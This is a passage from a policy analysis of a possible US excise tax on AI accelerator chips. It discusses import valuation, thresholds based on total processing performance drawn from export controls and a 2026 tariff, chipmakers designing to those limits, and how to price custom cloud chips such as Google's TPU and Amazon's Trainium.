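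The Superfund taxes, which lapsed in 1995 and returned in 2022, apply to 42 chemicals and to listed imports made from them. The tax on an imported substance equals the tax that would have applied to its chemical ingredients if they had been sold in the United States. If the importer doesn't supply enough information, the tax is 10 percent of the substance's value, unless the IRS has set a standard amount. Congress doubled this fallback rate from 5 percent when it revived the taxes.

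The fallback rate determines whether importers have a financial reason to declare the accelerators in a server. For the server from Mexico, an importer who declares the $30,000 accelerator owes $3,000. If the fallback rate is 10 percent of the server's $50,000 value, an importer who declares nothing owes $5,000, which is $2,000 more. At 5 percent, that importer would owe only $2,500 and would save $500 by not declaring the accelerator.

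Importers have had difficulty with the Superfund taxes. The IRS published its detailed proposed rules almost nine months after the taxes returned. Smith and Cortright warned in *Complexities of the Superfund Excise Taxes Require IRS Guidance* that companies could not be sure which chemical products were taxable, and that those that paid out of caution might lose business to those that did not. The list of taxable substances also keeps growing. The IRS announced 39 additions in a single notice (*Internal Revenue Bulletin*, 2025), and EY (2025) listed 61 new substances, each with its own customs code, conversion factor and tax rate.

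Accelerators should be easier to tax than chemicals in one important respect, because they remain intact inside the imported server. The assembler's parts list shows the model and number of chips, and an inspector can open the machine to check. Importers could therefore use the exact method for nearly every server, and the table or the fallback for the rest. The Superfund rules also suggest a way to exempt goods that contain only a small amount of the taxed item. The IRS adds a substance to the list if taxable chemicals make up more than 20 percent of its materials by weight or value. A similar test by value could exempt a car or hospital scanner with one modest AI chip.

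### As production moves to the United States

Unlike an excise, a tariff loses revenue when factories move to the United States. The government may give up some of that revenue before factories move. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a planned broad chip tariff would exempt companies that commit to manufacturing in the country.

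More domestic production would shift an excise from importers toward designers. If a factory in Arizona finishes an accelerator and the designer sells it to a server maker in Texas, the sale is clearly within US jurisdiction and the designer can pay the tax. The shift would be gradual, because a chip fabricated in Arizona may still go to Taiwan for packaging. A tax on finished accelerators would not apply when that chip left the country, and the importer would pay it when the chip returned.

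The tax would need a rule for chips that leave the country and return. Suppose the designer sends a chip finished in Arizona to the Mexican plant, tax-free as an export, and it comes back inside a server. The ozone rules disregard any part of an imported product's manufacture that took place in the United States. That made sense for chemicals, which had normally been taxed already, but the same rule would leave this chip untaxed. A chip excise should instead give relief only if the tax has been paid and not refunded.

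The timing of payment could also affect where companies build servers. If mounting an imported chip on a board counts as its first use, a server maker in Texas owes the tax during assembly, while a competitor in Mexico pays nothing until its finished server crosses the border. One solution is in the ozone rules, which let a company that assembles televisions in the United States from imported circuits choose to pay when it sells the televisions, as long as it does so consistently.

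A tariff proposal from November 2026 would create a larger bias of this kind. It would tax goods from Taiwan at a main rate of 15 percent under Section 301, a law on unfair foreign trade practices. *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026) reports that the draft exempts complete servers, processing units and chips, but exempts power supplies and cooling fans only if they are for civil aircraft. A complete AI server could therefore arrive from Taiwan free of the new tariff, while a company that imported the same power supplies and fans to build the server in Texas would pay it on those parts.

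## Deciding which chips are taxed

Manufacturers and importers have to know which of their chips are taxed. A law could define those chips by a list of products, a customs code, a technical threshold, how the seller markets them or how the buyer uses them.

### Five ways to draw the line

A product list names the taxed models, so every company knows which of its chips are taxed. But a new model goes untaxed until somebody adds it to the list. A list that included one company's chip and omitted its competitor's would also repeat the unequal treatment that IBM sued over.

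Customs codes already appear on every import declaration, but they mostly sort goods by form rather than computing power. The 2026 tariff starts from three codes that cover computer processing units, other computer units and parts, so a motherboard for a home computer can share a code with an AI accelerator. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, every importer using these codes must declare whether its goods meet the tariff's other conditions. The three codes also miss unmounted chips, which belong under a separate heading for integrated circuits. Chips made and sold within the United States don't receive an import code, so an excise would need another definition for them.

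A technical threshold applies to any maker's chip, including a new model on the day it goes on sale. But makers can design chips to fall just below it.

US export controls depend partly on how a chip is marketed. They exempt many less powerful chips that the maker has not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters." Advertisements are easy to check, but a seller can leave datacenters out of them, and a buyer can still use the chips in one.

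A definition based on use comes closest to what lawmakers care about, but it is the hardest to enforce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department export rule, restricts chips for foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies, among others. It makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a social media user sees next. A chip that ranks videos today could train a language model next month, and nobody could detect the change by inspecting the chip.

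### Total processing performance

The export controls measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. Each multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula doubles the figure because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The bit length is the size of the larger number going into the multiplication. Multiplying by it puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has the same TPP, 4,800, as one that performs 600 trillion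 8-bit operations.

If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts as its TPP. AMD's MI355X performs about 2,517 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 40,300. AMD also lists about 10,066 trillion 6-bit operations per second, which gives about 60,400. Supporting 6-bit operations therefore raises the chip's TPP by half, even though it doesn't help customers who work in 16 bits.

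A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. Without it, a maker could divide one powerful chip into several smaller ones that each fell below the TPP threshold. The area includes only logic silicon made with the three-dimensional transistors used in advanced manufacturing, so a maker cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon made with older methods. The processor in Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and an area of about 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 19.

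The main export-control category covers chips with either:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

A less restricted category covers chips below those limits with either:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Chips with a TPP below 4,800 fall outside both categories if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November rule, lists no change to these numbers.

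TPP normally comes from the maker's published figures, which a tax office would want to check. For certain chips bound for China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from each shipment. A tax office could use the same method at modest cost, since one test of a model would cover thousands of identical chips.

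The tax office could also presume that a chip is taxable until the maker shows otherwise, which would put the burden of proof on the companies that know the chip best. Under the export rules, foundries and packagers must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data center chip. A trusted designer can overcome the presumption by attesting to the chip's TPP and density. An approved packager can do so by confirming that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, a number it can estimate from the chip's area and manufacturing process.

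### The 2026 tariff's narrow window

The American tariff uses TPP together with memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between the processor and its memory chips. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the proclamation that imposed the tariff, covers a chip, or a product containing one, if it fits either of two windows:

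- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second (GB/s)
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, and memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s

Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the main version of the H200, but that speed depends on sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. The tariff counts only dense arithmetic, without the shortcut, so the figure is halved to about 989.5 trillion. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. With memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, the H200 is inside the first window. An importer who used the advertised speed would get a TPP of 31,664 and wrongly conclude that the chip was exempt.

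AMD's specifications for the MI325X list 1,307.4 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 20,918, and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. These figures put the chip inside the second window. The table shows the same calculation for other chips, based on their makers' published specifications.

| Chip | Main market | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Does the tariff's technical test cover it? |
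|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 SXM | AI | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes, first window |
| AMD MI325X | AI | 20,918 | 6,000 | Yes, second window |
| Nvidia H200 NVL | AI | 13,368 | 4,800 | No, TPP too low |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | AI | 15,832 | 3,350 | No, bandwidth too low |
| AMD MI300X | AI | 20,918 | 5,200 | No, bandwidth too low |
| AMD MI355X | AI | 60,398 | 8,000 | No, both too high |
| AMD MI300A | Scientific computing | 15,690 | 5,300 | No, bandwidth too high |
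| AMD MI250X | Scientific computing | 6,128 | 3,277 | No, both too low |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,704 | 1,792 | No, both too low |

The two numerical windows work much like a list of specific products. The White House fact sheet named the H200 and the MI325X, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026) points out. The government aimed the tariff mainly at chips passing through the United States on their way to China, so the tariff did not need to cover faster models. The Next Web observed that the narrow range also excludes laptops.

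Even so, the windows may miss one version of a chip they target. The H200 NVL, a card for ordinary servers, runs more slowly than the main version, and its TPP is about 5 percent below the lower limit. Customs might still treat it as covered, because the tariff uses the highest speed the maker claims for the chip, and the two versions share a processor design. A tax law should specify whether TPP is calculated for the processor or for the product that contains it.

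A general excise should set a lower limit but no upper limit. The H200 would leave the first window if its memory became about 4 percent faster, so Nvidia could avoid the tax by improving the chip. The January export rule prevents this for sales to China because it admits only models that were already on sale in the United States, but an excise on all sales would have no such protection.

### Gaming and scientific chips

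A floor at the main export threshold of 4,800 would tax every chip in the table, including the gaming card. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the RTX 5090, again with sparsity. Halving that figure to remove the effect of sparsity, then multiplying by the bit length of four, gives 6,704. The marketing exemption wouldn't cover the card, because it applies only below 4,800.

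Raising the floor to 7,000 would exempt the RTX 5090, but also the MI250X and Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, which has a TPP of 4,992. Adding a condition on memory would better separate gaming cards from AI chips, because gaming cards use graphics memory and most powerful AI chips use high-bandwidth memory. A law could tax only chips that have both a TPP of at least 4,800 and high-bandwidth memory. This would miss some AI hardware, such as Nvidia's L40S, a data center card with graphics memory.

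Technical tests cannot separate scientific chips from AI chips in the same way. AMD's *Instinct MI325X 5 Reasons Why* mentions two American supercomputers that use its Instinct accelerators, Frontier and El Capitan. Frontier uses the MI250X, and El Capitan uses the MI300A. The MI300A's total processing performance (TPP) is within 1 percent of the H200's, and its memory is faster than the H200's.

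A scientific chip could exceed the threshold even without its AI features. Simulations often need 64-bit arithmetic, and TPP gives each 64-bit operation four times the weight of a 16-bit one. AMD (2024) lists 95.7 trillion 64-bit matrix operations per second for the MI250X, which gives a TPP of about 6,125. The chip would therefore exceed the 4,800 threshold even if it could do only 64-bit arithmetic. A tax aimed at AI could exclude this arithmetic by counting only operations of 16 bits or fewer, but the MI250X would still be taxable because its 16-bit speed gives almost the same TPP.

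AMD's MI300A combines a general-purpose processor, a graphics processor and memory in one package, so a percentage tax on its price would also tax the general-purpose processor, even though such processors would be untaxed when sold separately.

### Three ways to treat chips with several uses

Lawmakers who want to spare gamers or laboratories could exempt certain products, exempt buyers who certify how they use the chips, or tax every sale and refund some of the tax.

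Exempting products costs the least to enforce because the tax office reviews each model once and does not need to know who buys it. Anyone may legally buy or resell the exempt chips, so AI companies could avoid the tax by buying them directly. With gaming cards, this is probably a modest problem. Although an RTX 5090 at its launch price of $1,999 offered about six times as much TPP per dollar as a $30,000 H200, large AI companies still buy data center chips because these have far more memory and connect to each other much faster. A 10 percent tax would hardly change that choice, though a small company whose model fits on one card might switch.

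A product exemption for the MI300A would be much riskier, because AI companies could then buy a chip comparable to the H200 untaxed.

With a certificate, a university can buy the same chip as an AI company but declare that the chip is for research. The tax office then has to check many buyers, and keep checking for as long as the chip is useful. The tariff's exemptions for consumer and industrial applications are broad and not defined further, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *From Chips to Minerals* (2026). White & Case found no instructions on how importers should prove their claims, although customs requires evidence of actual use for some other goods, such as farm machinery.

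A buyer could truthfully certify that a chip is for an exempt use, then resell it to someone who uses it for a taxed purpose. On a $30,000 chip with a 10 percent tax, the two could share a saving of $3,000. Congress could make the tax due whenever an exempt chip changes hands, and track chips by serial number. But a laboratory could still keep an exempt chip and rent its computing power to an AI developer, and only the laboratory's computer logs and accounts would show the change in use.

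Export controls have run into problems with both diversion and remote rental. The November 2026 rule requires licenses for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might divert them. It also covers remote rental. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes reports of deals worth $12 billion between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, in which some of the chips may have ended up in China. Smugglers can earn much more from a banned chip than a tax cheat could save on a legal one, so people would probably try less hard to evade an excise tax. The penalties for evading it would probably be lighter too.

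If the government taxes every sale and pays refunds, buyers must provide evidence before they receive any money. The tax office can concentrate on those who claim, and buyers with weak cases may not apply. But honest buyers have to wait for their money. At 8 percent interest, a laboratory that waits a year for a refund of $3,000 per chip loses $240 on each one. As with certificates, an owner could also switch a chip to a taxed use after the refund is paid, and would keep the money unless the law required repayment.

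Refunds are practical for a few large claimants, such as supercomputing centers, but not for millions of gamers claiming back $200 each. The cheapest workable arrangement is probably to exempt gaming cards as a product category and offer refunds for scientific machines. Owners would repay the refund if they sold the chips or rented them out for AI within, say, four years.

Congress could also exempt small users, whatever they use the chips for. The November rule applies only when a data center, or a linked group of them, provides more than 12 million TPP to the restricted companies. That is about 758 H200s or only 199 MI355Xs. A chip designer cannot apply such a limit at the time of sale because it does not know how many chips the buyer has from other suppliers. A yearly refund to small owners could work, as long as related companies had to count their chips together.

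### How Nvidia designed chips for the export limits

The export rules of October 2022 restricted chips that had both a TPP of 4,800 or more and a connection to other chips of at least 600 GB/s. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power but a slower connection, at 400 GB/s. It then cut the H100's connection from 900 to 400 GB/s and called the result the H800. The H800 had more than three times the TPP threshold, but exports were legal because its connection was slower than 600 GB/s.

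In October 2023 the government dropped the connection speed from the test and added performance density, as the National Law Review explained. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) contains the change. Nvidia responded with chips that fitted the new numbers closely:

- **RTX 4090D.** Nvidia's leading gaming card, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,285. The version for China had about 4,708, just 2 percent below the limit. Its density was still well above 5.92, so it escaped only because Nvidia sold it for gaming.
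- **H20.** This data center chip had a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 limit of the less restricted category, and a density of about 2.9, just below 3.2. Nvidia cut its computing power to about 15 percent of the H100's but gave it faster memory, at 4,000 GB/s instead of 3,350.

The H20's fast memory made it useful for running trained AI models, where moving data often limits speed more than arithmetic does. In April 2025 the government began requiring licenses for the H20 and other chips that matched its memory or connection speed. Its January 2026 rule and the accompanying tariff cover chips based on memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

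These four chips show that a maker can design to within a few percent of a numerical limit and will improve whatever the limit does not measure. But these examples probably overstate the response to a tax. Nvidia could not sell a chip above the export limit in China without a license that the government was likely to refuse, so it stood to lose the whole market. A tax would only add 10 percent to the cost of a chip above the threshold, and no AI company would accept an H20 in place of an H100 to avoid paying it. The tax would mainly distort chips that are already close to the threshold, such as gaming cards and cheaper data center chips.

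### Gradual rates and aging thresholds

A cutoff can let a chipmaker avoid a large tax by making a tiny change in design. Suppose the tax is 10 percent of the price of any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The tax on a $30,000 chip with a TPP of 4,900 is $3,000, and its maker can avoid all of it by slowing the chip by slightly more than 2 percent. Economists call a jump in tax at a cutoff a notch.

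Suppose instead that the rate starts at zero at 4,800 and rises steadily to 10 percent at 9,600. The tax on the same chip is now about 0.2 percent, or $63, so its maker has little reason to slow it down. A gradual rate still rewards lower performance, but each small reduction saves only a little tax. It also makes measurement errors less costly. But the exact TPP then affects the bill for every chip between 4,800 and 9,600, so the tax office has more figures to verify. And a gradual rate based only on TPP would still encourage designs like the H20, with modest arithmetic and fast memory.

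Any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. In 2022 the government set the limit at 4,800, just below the A100's TPP, and by 2025 a gaming card exceeded both. A lighter export control in the same package covered chips capable of 8 trillion operations per second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Microsoft now requires at least 40 trillion for the AI processor in a laptop that carries its Copilot+ label. A tax with a low threshold would likewise spread from data center chips to those in ordinary computers, without any vote to extend it. By contrast, the tariff's windows will cover fewer sales as buyers move on from the H200 and the MI325X.

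Governments have had to revise such limits before. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* records that the United States raised its limit for computers after a meeting of countries that coordinate their export controls. The foundry rule schedules increases in advance, raising the transistor limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory from 30 billion to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion in 2029.

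A tax could follow a similar schedule, but a guess made years in advance may be badly wrong. The tax could instead set its floor each year at a fraction of the TPP of the fastest chip on sale, which would track progress without new legislation. Either method gives buyers a reason to delay a purchase if a chip will soon fall below the floor. A gradual rate reduces that problem too, since a small rise in the floor would lower the tax on each chip only slightly.

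## Chips that cloud companies design for their own use

After a law defines which chips are taxable, a percentage tax must still be calculated from a price, but many custom accelerators never have a market price.

### TPU, Trainium, Maia and MTIA

| Accelerator | Design partners | Best available count | Use by other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Broadcom, MediaTek | About 800,000 shipped by Broadcom in the third quarter of 2026 | Rented, leased and, since 2026, sold |
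| Amazon Trainium | Marvell, Alchip | 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026 | Rented, mostly to Anthropic |
| Microsoft Maia | Marvell | None | No known chip sales |
| Meta MTIA | Broadcom | None | No known chip sales |

TSMC fabricates all four and packages at least the TPU and Trainium, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). The article also cites a forecast that custom accelerator shipments will grow 44.6 percent in 2026, compared with 16.1 percent for merchant GPUs.

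Google has the largest program. The research group Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. Google designs the overall architecture of a TPU. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Broadcom then does the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (Liu, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese designer MediaTek is a second supplier and that Google is adding more.

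Broadcom's third-quarter TPU shipments were about 65 percent higher than in the second quarter and equaled 2 million Nvidia H100s in computing power, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You). *Google 開始銷售 TPU 晶片，正式跨足半導體供應商行列* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026) gives a market estimate of about 3 million TPUs produced in all of 2026, lowered from 4 million because TSMC could not package enough of them.

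Google recorded its first revenue from selling TPU hardware in the second quarter of 2026, though it still keeps most of the chips (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, an October newsletter post, that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs and that Oracle will offer them in its own cloud from 2027. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing includes $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom.

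Amazon does more of the work itself, through Annapurna Labs, a chip designer it bought. It pays Marvell and Alchip for help, but Epoch AI reports that they earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from the TPU. Microsoft and Meta disclose less about their chips, but Meta spent about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, which gives some idea of the scale of its program.

### A fourfold difference in tax

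Suppose the tax is 20 percent. The tax on a merchant chip priced at $30,000 is $6,000. A custom chip with equal performance costs its owner $7,500, so a tax on that cost is $1,500. If the law taxes only sales and the owner makes the chip through its own subsidiary, there may be no tax.

Most of the difference is the seller's profit. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make, and uses a gross margin of roughly 75 percent for Nvidia's GPUs. At that margin, a $30,000 chip costs $7,500 to make, the same as the custom chip. A tax on the foundry's invoice would apply to an even smaller amount, because that invoice doesn't include the memory.

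Real prices also show a lower tax on chips that cloud companies design for themselves. Epoch AI puts the average price of an Nvidia H100 at around $25,000 and cites an estimate of $4,000 for Amazon's Trainium2, which has about two-thirds of the H100's arithmetic speed. A 20 percent tax would be $5,000 on the H100 and about $1,200 on an equal amount of Trainium2 computing power. The gap is narrower for Google because its supplier, Broadcom, also takes a margin. Google pays about $12,000 for a seventh-generation TPU that costs Broadcom about $5,000, so the tax would be about $2,400.

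If sellers passed on the whole tax, both chips in the example would cost 20 percent more, and the merchant chip would still cost four times as much as the custom one. But buyers also pay for buildings, networking and power. If these add $15,000 per chip and are not taxed, the tax raises the total cost of using the merchant chip by 13 percent, from $45,000 to $51,000, and that of the custom chip by 7 percent, from $22,500 to $24,000.

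The tax would also make it easier to justify designing a chip. If a design program costs $1 billion (an illustrative figure) and each custom chip saves its owner $22,500, the program pays for itself after about 44,000 chips. With the tax, the saving rises to $27,000 per chip and the break-even point falls to about 37,000 chips. That might lead a few more large buyers to design their own. OpenAI already has a custom chip with Broadcom, due for deployment by the end of 2026. A company that needs 5,000 accelerators would still have to buy them, and would pay $6,000 in tax on each merchant chip while its largest competitors paid $1,500 on each of their custom chips.

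The immediate shift in demand would probably be modest. Packaging is scarce, and Broadcom's chief executive said the company could ship significantly more chips but wondered whether data centers would be ready for them (quoted in Millward, *Broadcom Q3 Results*, 2026). Companies that can build their own chips already have a strong reason to do so. Google says servers with its own chips recover their cost in less than a year, compared with less than two years for its AI servers overall (Liu, *Google TPU pays back investment in 1 year*, 2026). The disadvantage for smaller companies seems the more serious problem.

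Google would also have a reason to stop selling TPUs. If it sold the $7,500 chip to OpenAI for $25,000, the tax would be $5,000. If it kept the chip and rented out the computing power, the tax would be $1,500.

### Taxing a company's own use

Under section 4218 of the US Internal Revenue Code, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Sec. 4218 Use by manufacturer or importer considered sale*, anyone who makes or imports a taxable article and then uses it owes tax as if they had sold it. IBM paid the business machines tax on computers it used itself. The Treasury regulations, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Use by manufacturer or importer considered sale*, give the example of a dairy that builds a truck body for its own deliveries. The tax is due when the use begins. Building a taxable part into an untaxed product counts as use, so an accelerator would be taxable once it went into an untaxed server.

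This rule would extend the tax to chips that nobody sells, but it applies only to a manufacturer or importer, and Google may be neither. If Broadcom counts as the TPU's manufacturer and sells it to Google in the United States, Broadcom owes tax on the sale and Google owes none for using the chip. If Google imports the chip itself, Google owes the tax. The tax is due in both cases, but the taxable price could be very different.

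A company that has paid tax on its own use owes nothing more if it later sells the article. Google could therefore run a TPU for a month, pay tax on a low estimated value, and then sell the chip at full price. Congress could prevent this by charging the difference in tax on any sale within, say, two years.

### Constructing a price

When a manufacturer uses its own product, the regulations base the tax on its lowest wholesale price, if it regularly sells the product at wholesale to independent buyers. Google's new TPU sales may not qualify, because the regulations count a sale as wholesale only if the buyer plans to resell the product, and Oracle and OpenAI want TPUs to use or rent out. If they don't qualify, the IRS would have to set the price after looking at how makers of similar products sell theirs.

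Section 4216 of the tax code, in GovInfo's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code*, replaces the actual sale price with a "constructive" price in certain cases. It would often be no help with custom chips, because the tax on a sale to a final user applies to the lower of the actual price and the highest wholesale price, which can reduce the tax but never raise it.

The IRS can substitute a higher price only when the sale was not at arm's length and the price was below fair market value. A sale is not at arm's length if one company controls the other, or if the two have a "special arrangement." The IRS could argue that Broadcom has such an arrangement with Google because Broadcom builds the TPU to Google's design. Broadcom would probably have the stronger argument, that two independent companies bargained over the $12,000 and that this is the market price of a chip it makes for one customer.

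Annapurna Labs and Amazon's cloud business are under common control, so the IRS could disregard any price between them. For affiliated companies the code has two formulas:

- **A fixed percentage.** If a manufacturer sells to an affiliated distributor, the taxable price is 90 percent of the lowest price that the distributor regularly charges independent retailers.
- **The industry's usual markup.** In the regulations' example, a manufacturer sells an article to its affiliate for $10, and the affiliate sells it to retailers for $15. Independent distributors pay $12 for similar articles and sell them for $16, keeping 25 percent. Taking 25 percent off $15 gives a taxable price of $11.25.

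Both formulas work backward from a sale to an independent retailer. Amazon puts Trainium chips in its own data centers, so there is no such sale.

When Google does sell TPUs, it sells them inside complete systems. Its cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, said Google was "selling much more than just a chip" (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*). If the maker doesn't sell the parts separately, the regulations allocate the system's price among them in proportion to cost. Suppose a system sells for $40,000 per TPU, and the hardware cost Google $20,000, including $12,000 for the TPU. The taxable share is 60 percent, or $24,000. But the system also includes software, which is expensive to develop and costs almost nothing to copy, so Google and the IRS could argue for years about how much of the cost to assign to the software.

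Section 4217 treats a manufacturer's lease as a sale and taxes each payment. A 20 percent tax on a chip leased for $10,000 a year for five years would total $10,000, compared with $6,000 on a $30,000 sale. The law caps the total at roughly the tax on a sale, but only if the manufacturer also sells the same model to independent buyers. A cloud customer who rents computing time is probably buying a service rather than leasing a chip, in which case only the owner's use would be taxable. Anthropic's leases through Broadcom might therefore be taxed far more than its rental of the same chips from Google Cloud.

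### Comparable chips and computing power

The IRS could estimate a custom chip's value from the price of a similar merchant chip. This works in the example because the two chips are equally powerful, and both would owe $6,000.

Real chips rarely match so well. You's figures imply that the average TPU shipped in the third quarter was as powerful as 2.5 H100s. At $25,000 per H100, the TPU would be valued at $62,500 and the tax would be $12,500, which is more than Google pays for a seventh-generation chip. Nvidia's newer GB200 is a fairer comparison. Epoch AI puts it at $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, so the tax would be $6,600 to $8,400. Google is also shortening the time between TPU generations to six months, according to *Google outlines AI compute expansion, speeds TPU cycle to 6 months* (Lin, 2026), so the IRS would need new comparisons about twice a year.

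If a custom chip is taxed on the price of a comparable Nvidia chip, the taxable price includes Nvidia's profit, which Google avoided paying by designing its own chip. Nvidia could also influence its competitors' taxes. If it raised its price by $5,000, the owner of a comparable custom chip would owe $1,000 more under a 20 percent tax.

A tax per unit of computing power can be calculated without assigning the chip a price. The own-use regulations already work this way for taxes based on weight or volume, such as those on tires and gasoline. A tax set to raise $6,000 from the merchant chip would also raise $6,000 from the custom one, leaving the difference in their cost at $22,500. Companies would then have no extra tax incentive to design their own chips, but the tax would equal 80 percent of the custom chip's cost.

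This approach depends on a chip's stated computing power being usable and verifiable. Peak speed can overstate how useful a specialized chip is, because a chip built for one company's software may do other work poorly. A company that never sells its chips has no need to advertise their speed, so the IRS would have to test them or trust the owner's figures.

### Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek as taxpayers

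Tom's Hardware reports that Broadcom and Marvell have about 95 percent of the business of helping other companies design AI chips, so taxing the design partners would involve few companies. Where a partner sells finished chips, its invoice covers more than the cost of production, so the tax on a seventh-generation TPU would be $2,400 instead of about $1,000.

Customers could weaken this approach by changing what they buy. Google could order wafers from TSMC and memory from Samsung, and pay Broadcom only for design work, which would make Broadcom's invoice much smaller. Existing rules offer some protection because the taxable price includes payment in "services, or other things" as well as money, plus part of the cost of any tools and dies the buyer supplies. But if Google owned the materials throughout, it might become the manufacturer, and the IRS would again have to estimate a price for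 chips that Google makes for its own use.

Google is already spreading its TPU orders across more suppliers. Broadcom's chief executive has conceded that the company is losing part of the TPU business, according to a bank's research note described in TechNews' *博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展* (2026). MediaTek and Alchip are Taiwanese, so the United States would generally have to collect the tax from whoever imports their chips.

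Congress could instead let the partners sell the chips tax-free and collect the tax from the cloud company. The tax code has a similar arrangement for companies that buy taxable parts to build into other products. But according to the text on GovInfo, these buyers can choose a different taxable price if they can prove it, and they would presumably do so only when that price was lower. A chip excise would have to leave this option out.

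If Congress wanted to keep a percentage tax, the least bad solution might be a fixed formula, as crude as the 90 percent rule. The company that commissions a custom chip would pay tax on, for example, twice the chip's full cost, including a share of the design work. Ignoring design costs, the tax on the $7,500 chip would be $3,000. That would cut the merchant chip's tax disadvantage from $4,500 to $3,000, and the IRS could check the figure against invoices. But the multiple would be arbitrary, and cloud companies would have a reason to shift costs from their chips to other parts of the server.

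## Taxing by value, by chip or by computing power

Custom chips are hard to tax as a percentage of price because many of them have no market price. Lawmakers could instead charge a fixed sum for each chip, for each unit of TPP (the export-control measure of computing power) or for each unit of memory bandwidth. These taxes can all be set to charge the same amount at first, but the amounts will differ once a better chip goes on sale.

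Suppose an old chip costs $30,000 and has 16,000 TPP and 4,000 gigabytes per second (GB/s) of memory bandwidth. Its successor costs $45,000 and has 40,000 TPP and 8,000 GB/s. The numbers are illustrative, though the old chip is close to an Nvidia H100.

| Tax | Old chip | Successor | Share of successor's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of price | $6,000 | $9,000 | 20% |
| $6,000 per chip | $6,000 | $6,000 | 13% |
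| $0.375 per unit of TPP | $6,000 | $15,000 | 33% |
| $1.50 per GB/s of bandwidth | $6,000 | $12,000 | 27% |

Of the four charges, only the TPP charge doesn't affect the choice between the two chips for a buyer who needs a given amount of computing power, even though it looks harshest on the new chip. A buyer who wants 400,000 TPP can get it from 25 old chips for $750,000 or 10 new ones for $450,000, so the new chips save $300,000. The TPP charge adds $150,000 to either purchase, leaving the saving unchanged. The percentage tax adds $150,000 to the old chips and $90,000 to the new ones, which increases the saving to $360,000. The per-chip charge increases it to $390,000.

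### Five years of improvement

Epoch AI estimates that TPP per dollar has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023 after adjusting for inflation, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Without the adjustment, growth is 45 percent. Epoch divides the total TPP of the chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them, so chips that sell more have more weight in the estimate. Epoch's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, still gives 49 percent.

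In constant 2025 dollars, a dollar spent on chips bought an average of about 0.56 TPP in early 2023 and 1.4 TPP at the end of 2025. An inflation-adjusted charge of $0.375 per TPP would therefore have risen from 21 percent of the average price to about 53 percent in less than three years, assuming the charge didn't change which chips buyers chose or the prices of those chips.

The next table projects the four taxes on a typical new chip, assuming that TPP per dollar grows 45 percent a year and chip prices rise 20 percent a year. The price assumption is close to the long-run record. By Epoch's figures, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, or an increase of 21 percent a year. The table also assumes that bandwidth grows 2.5 times every two years, based on the rise of two to three times per generation in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*.

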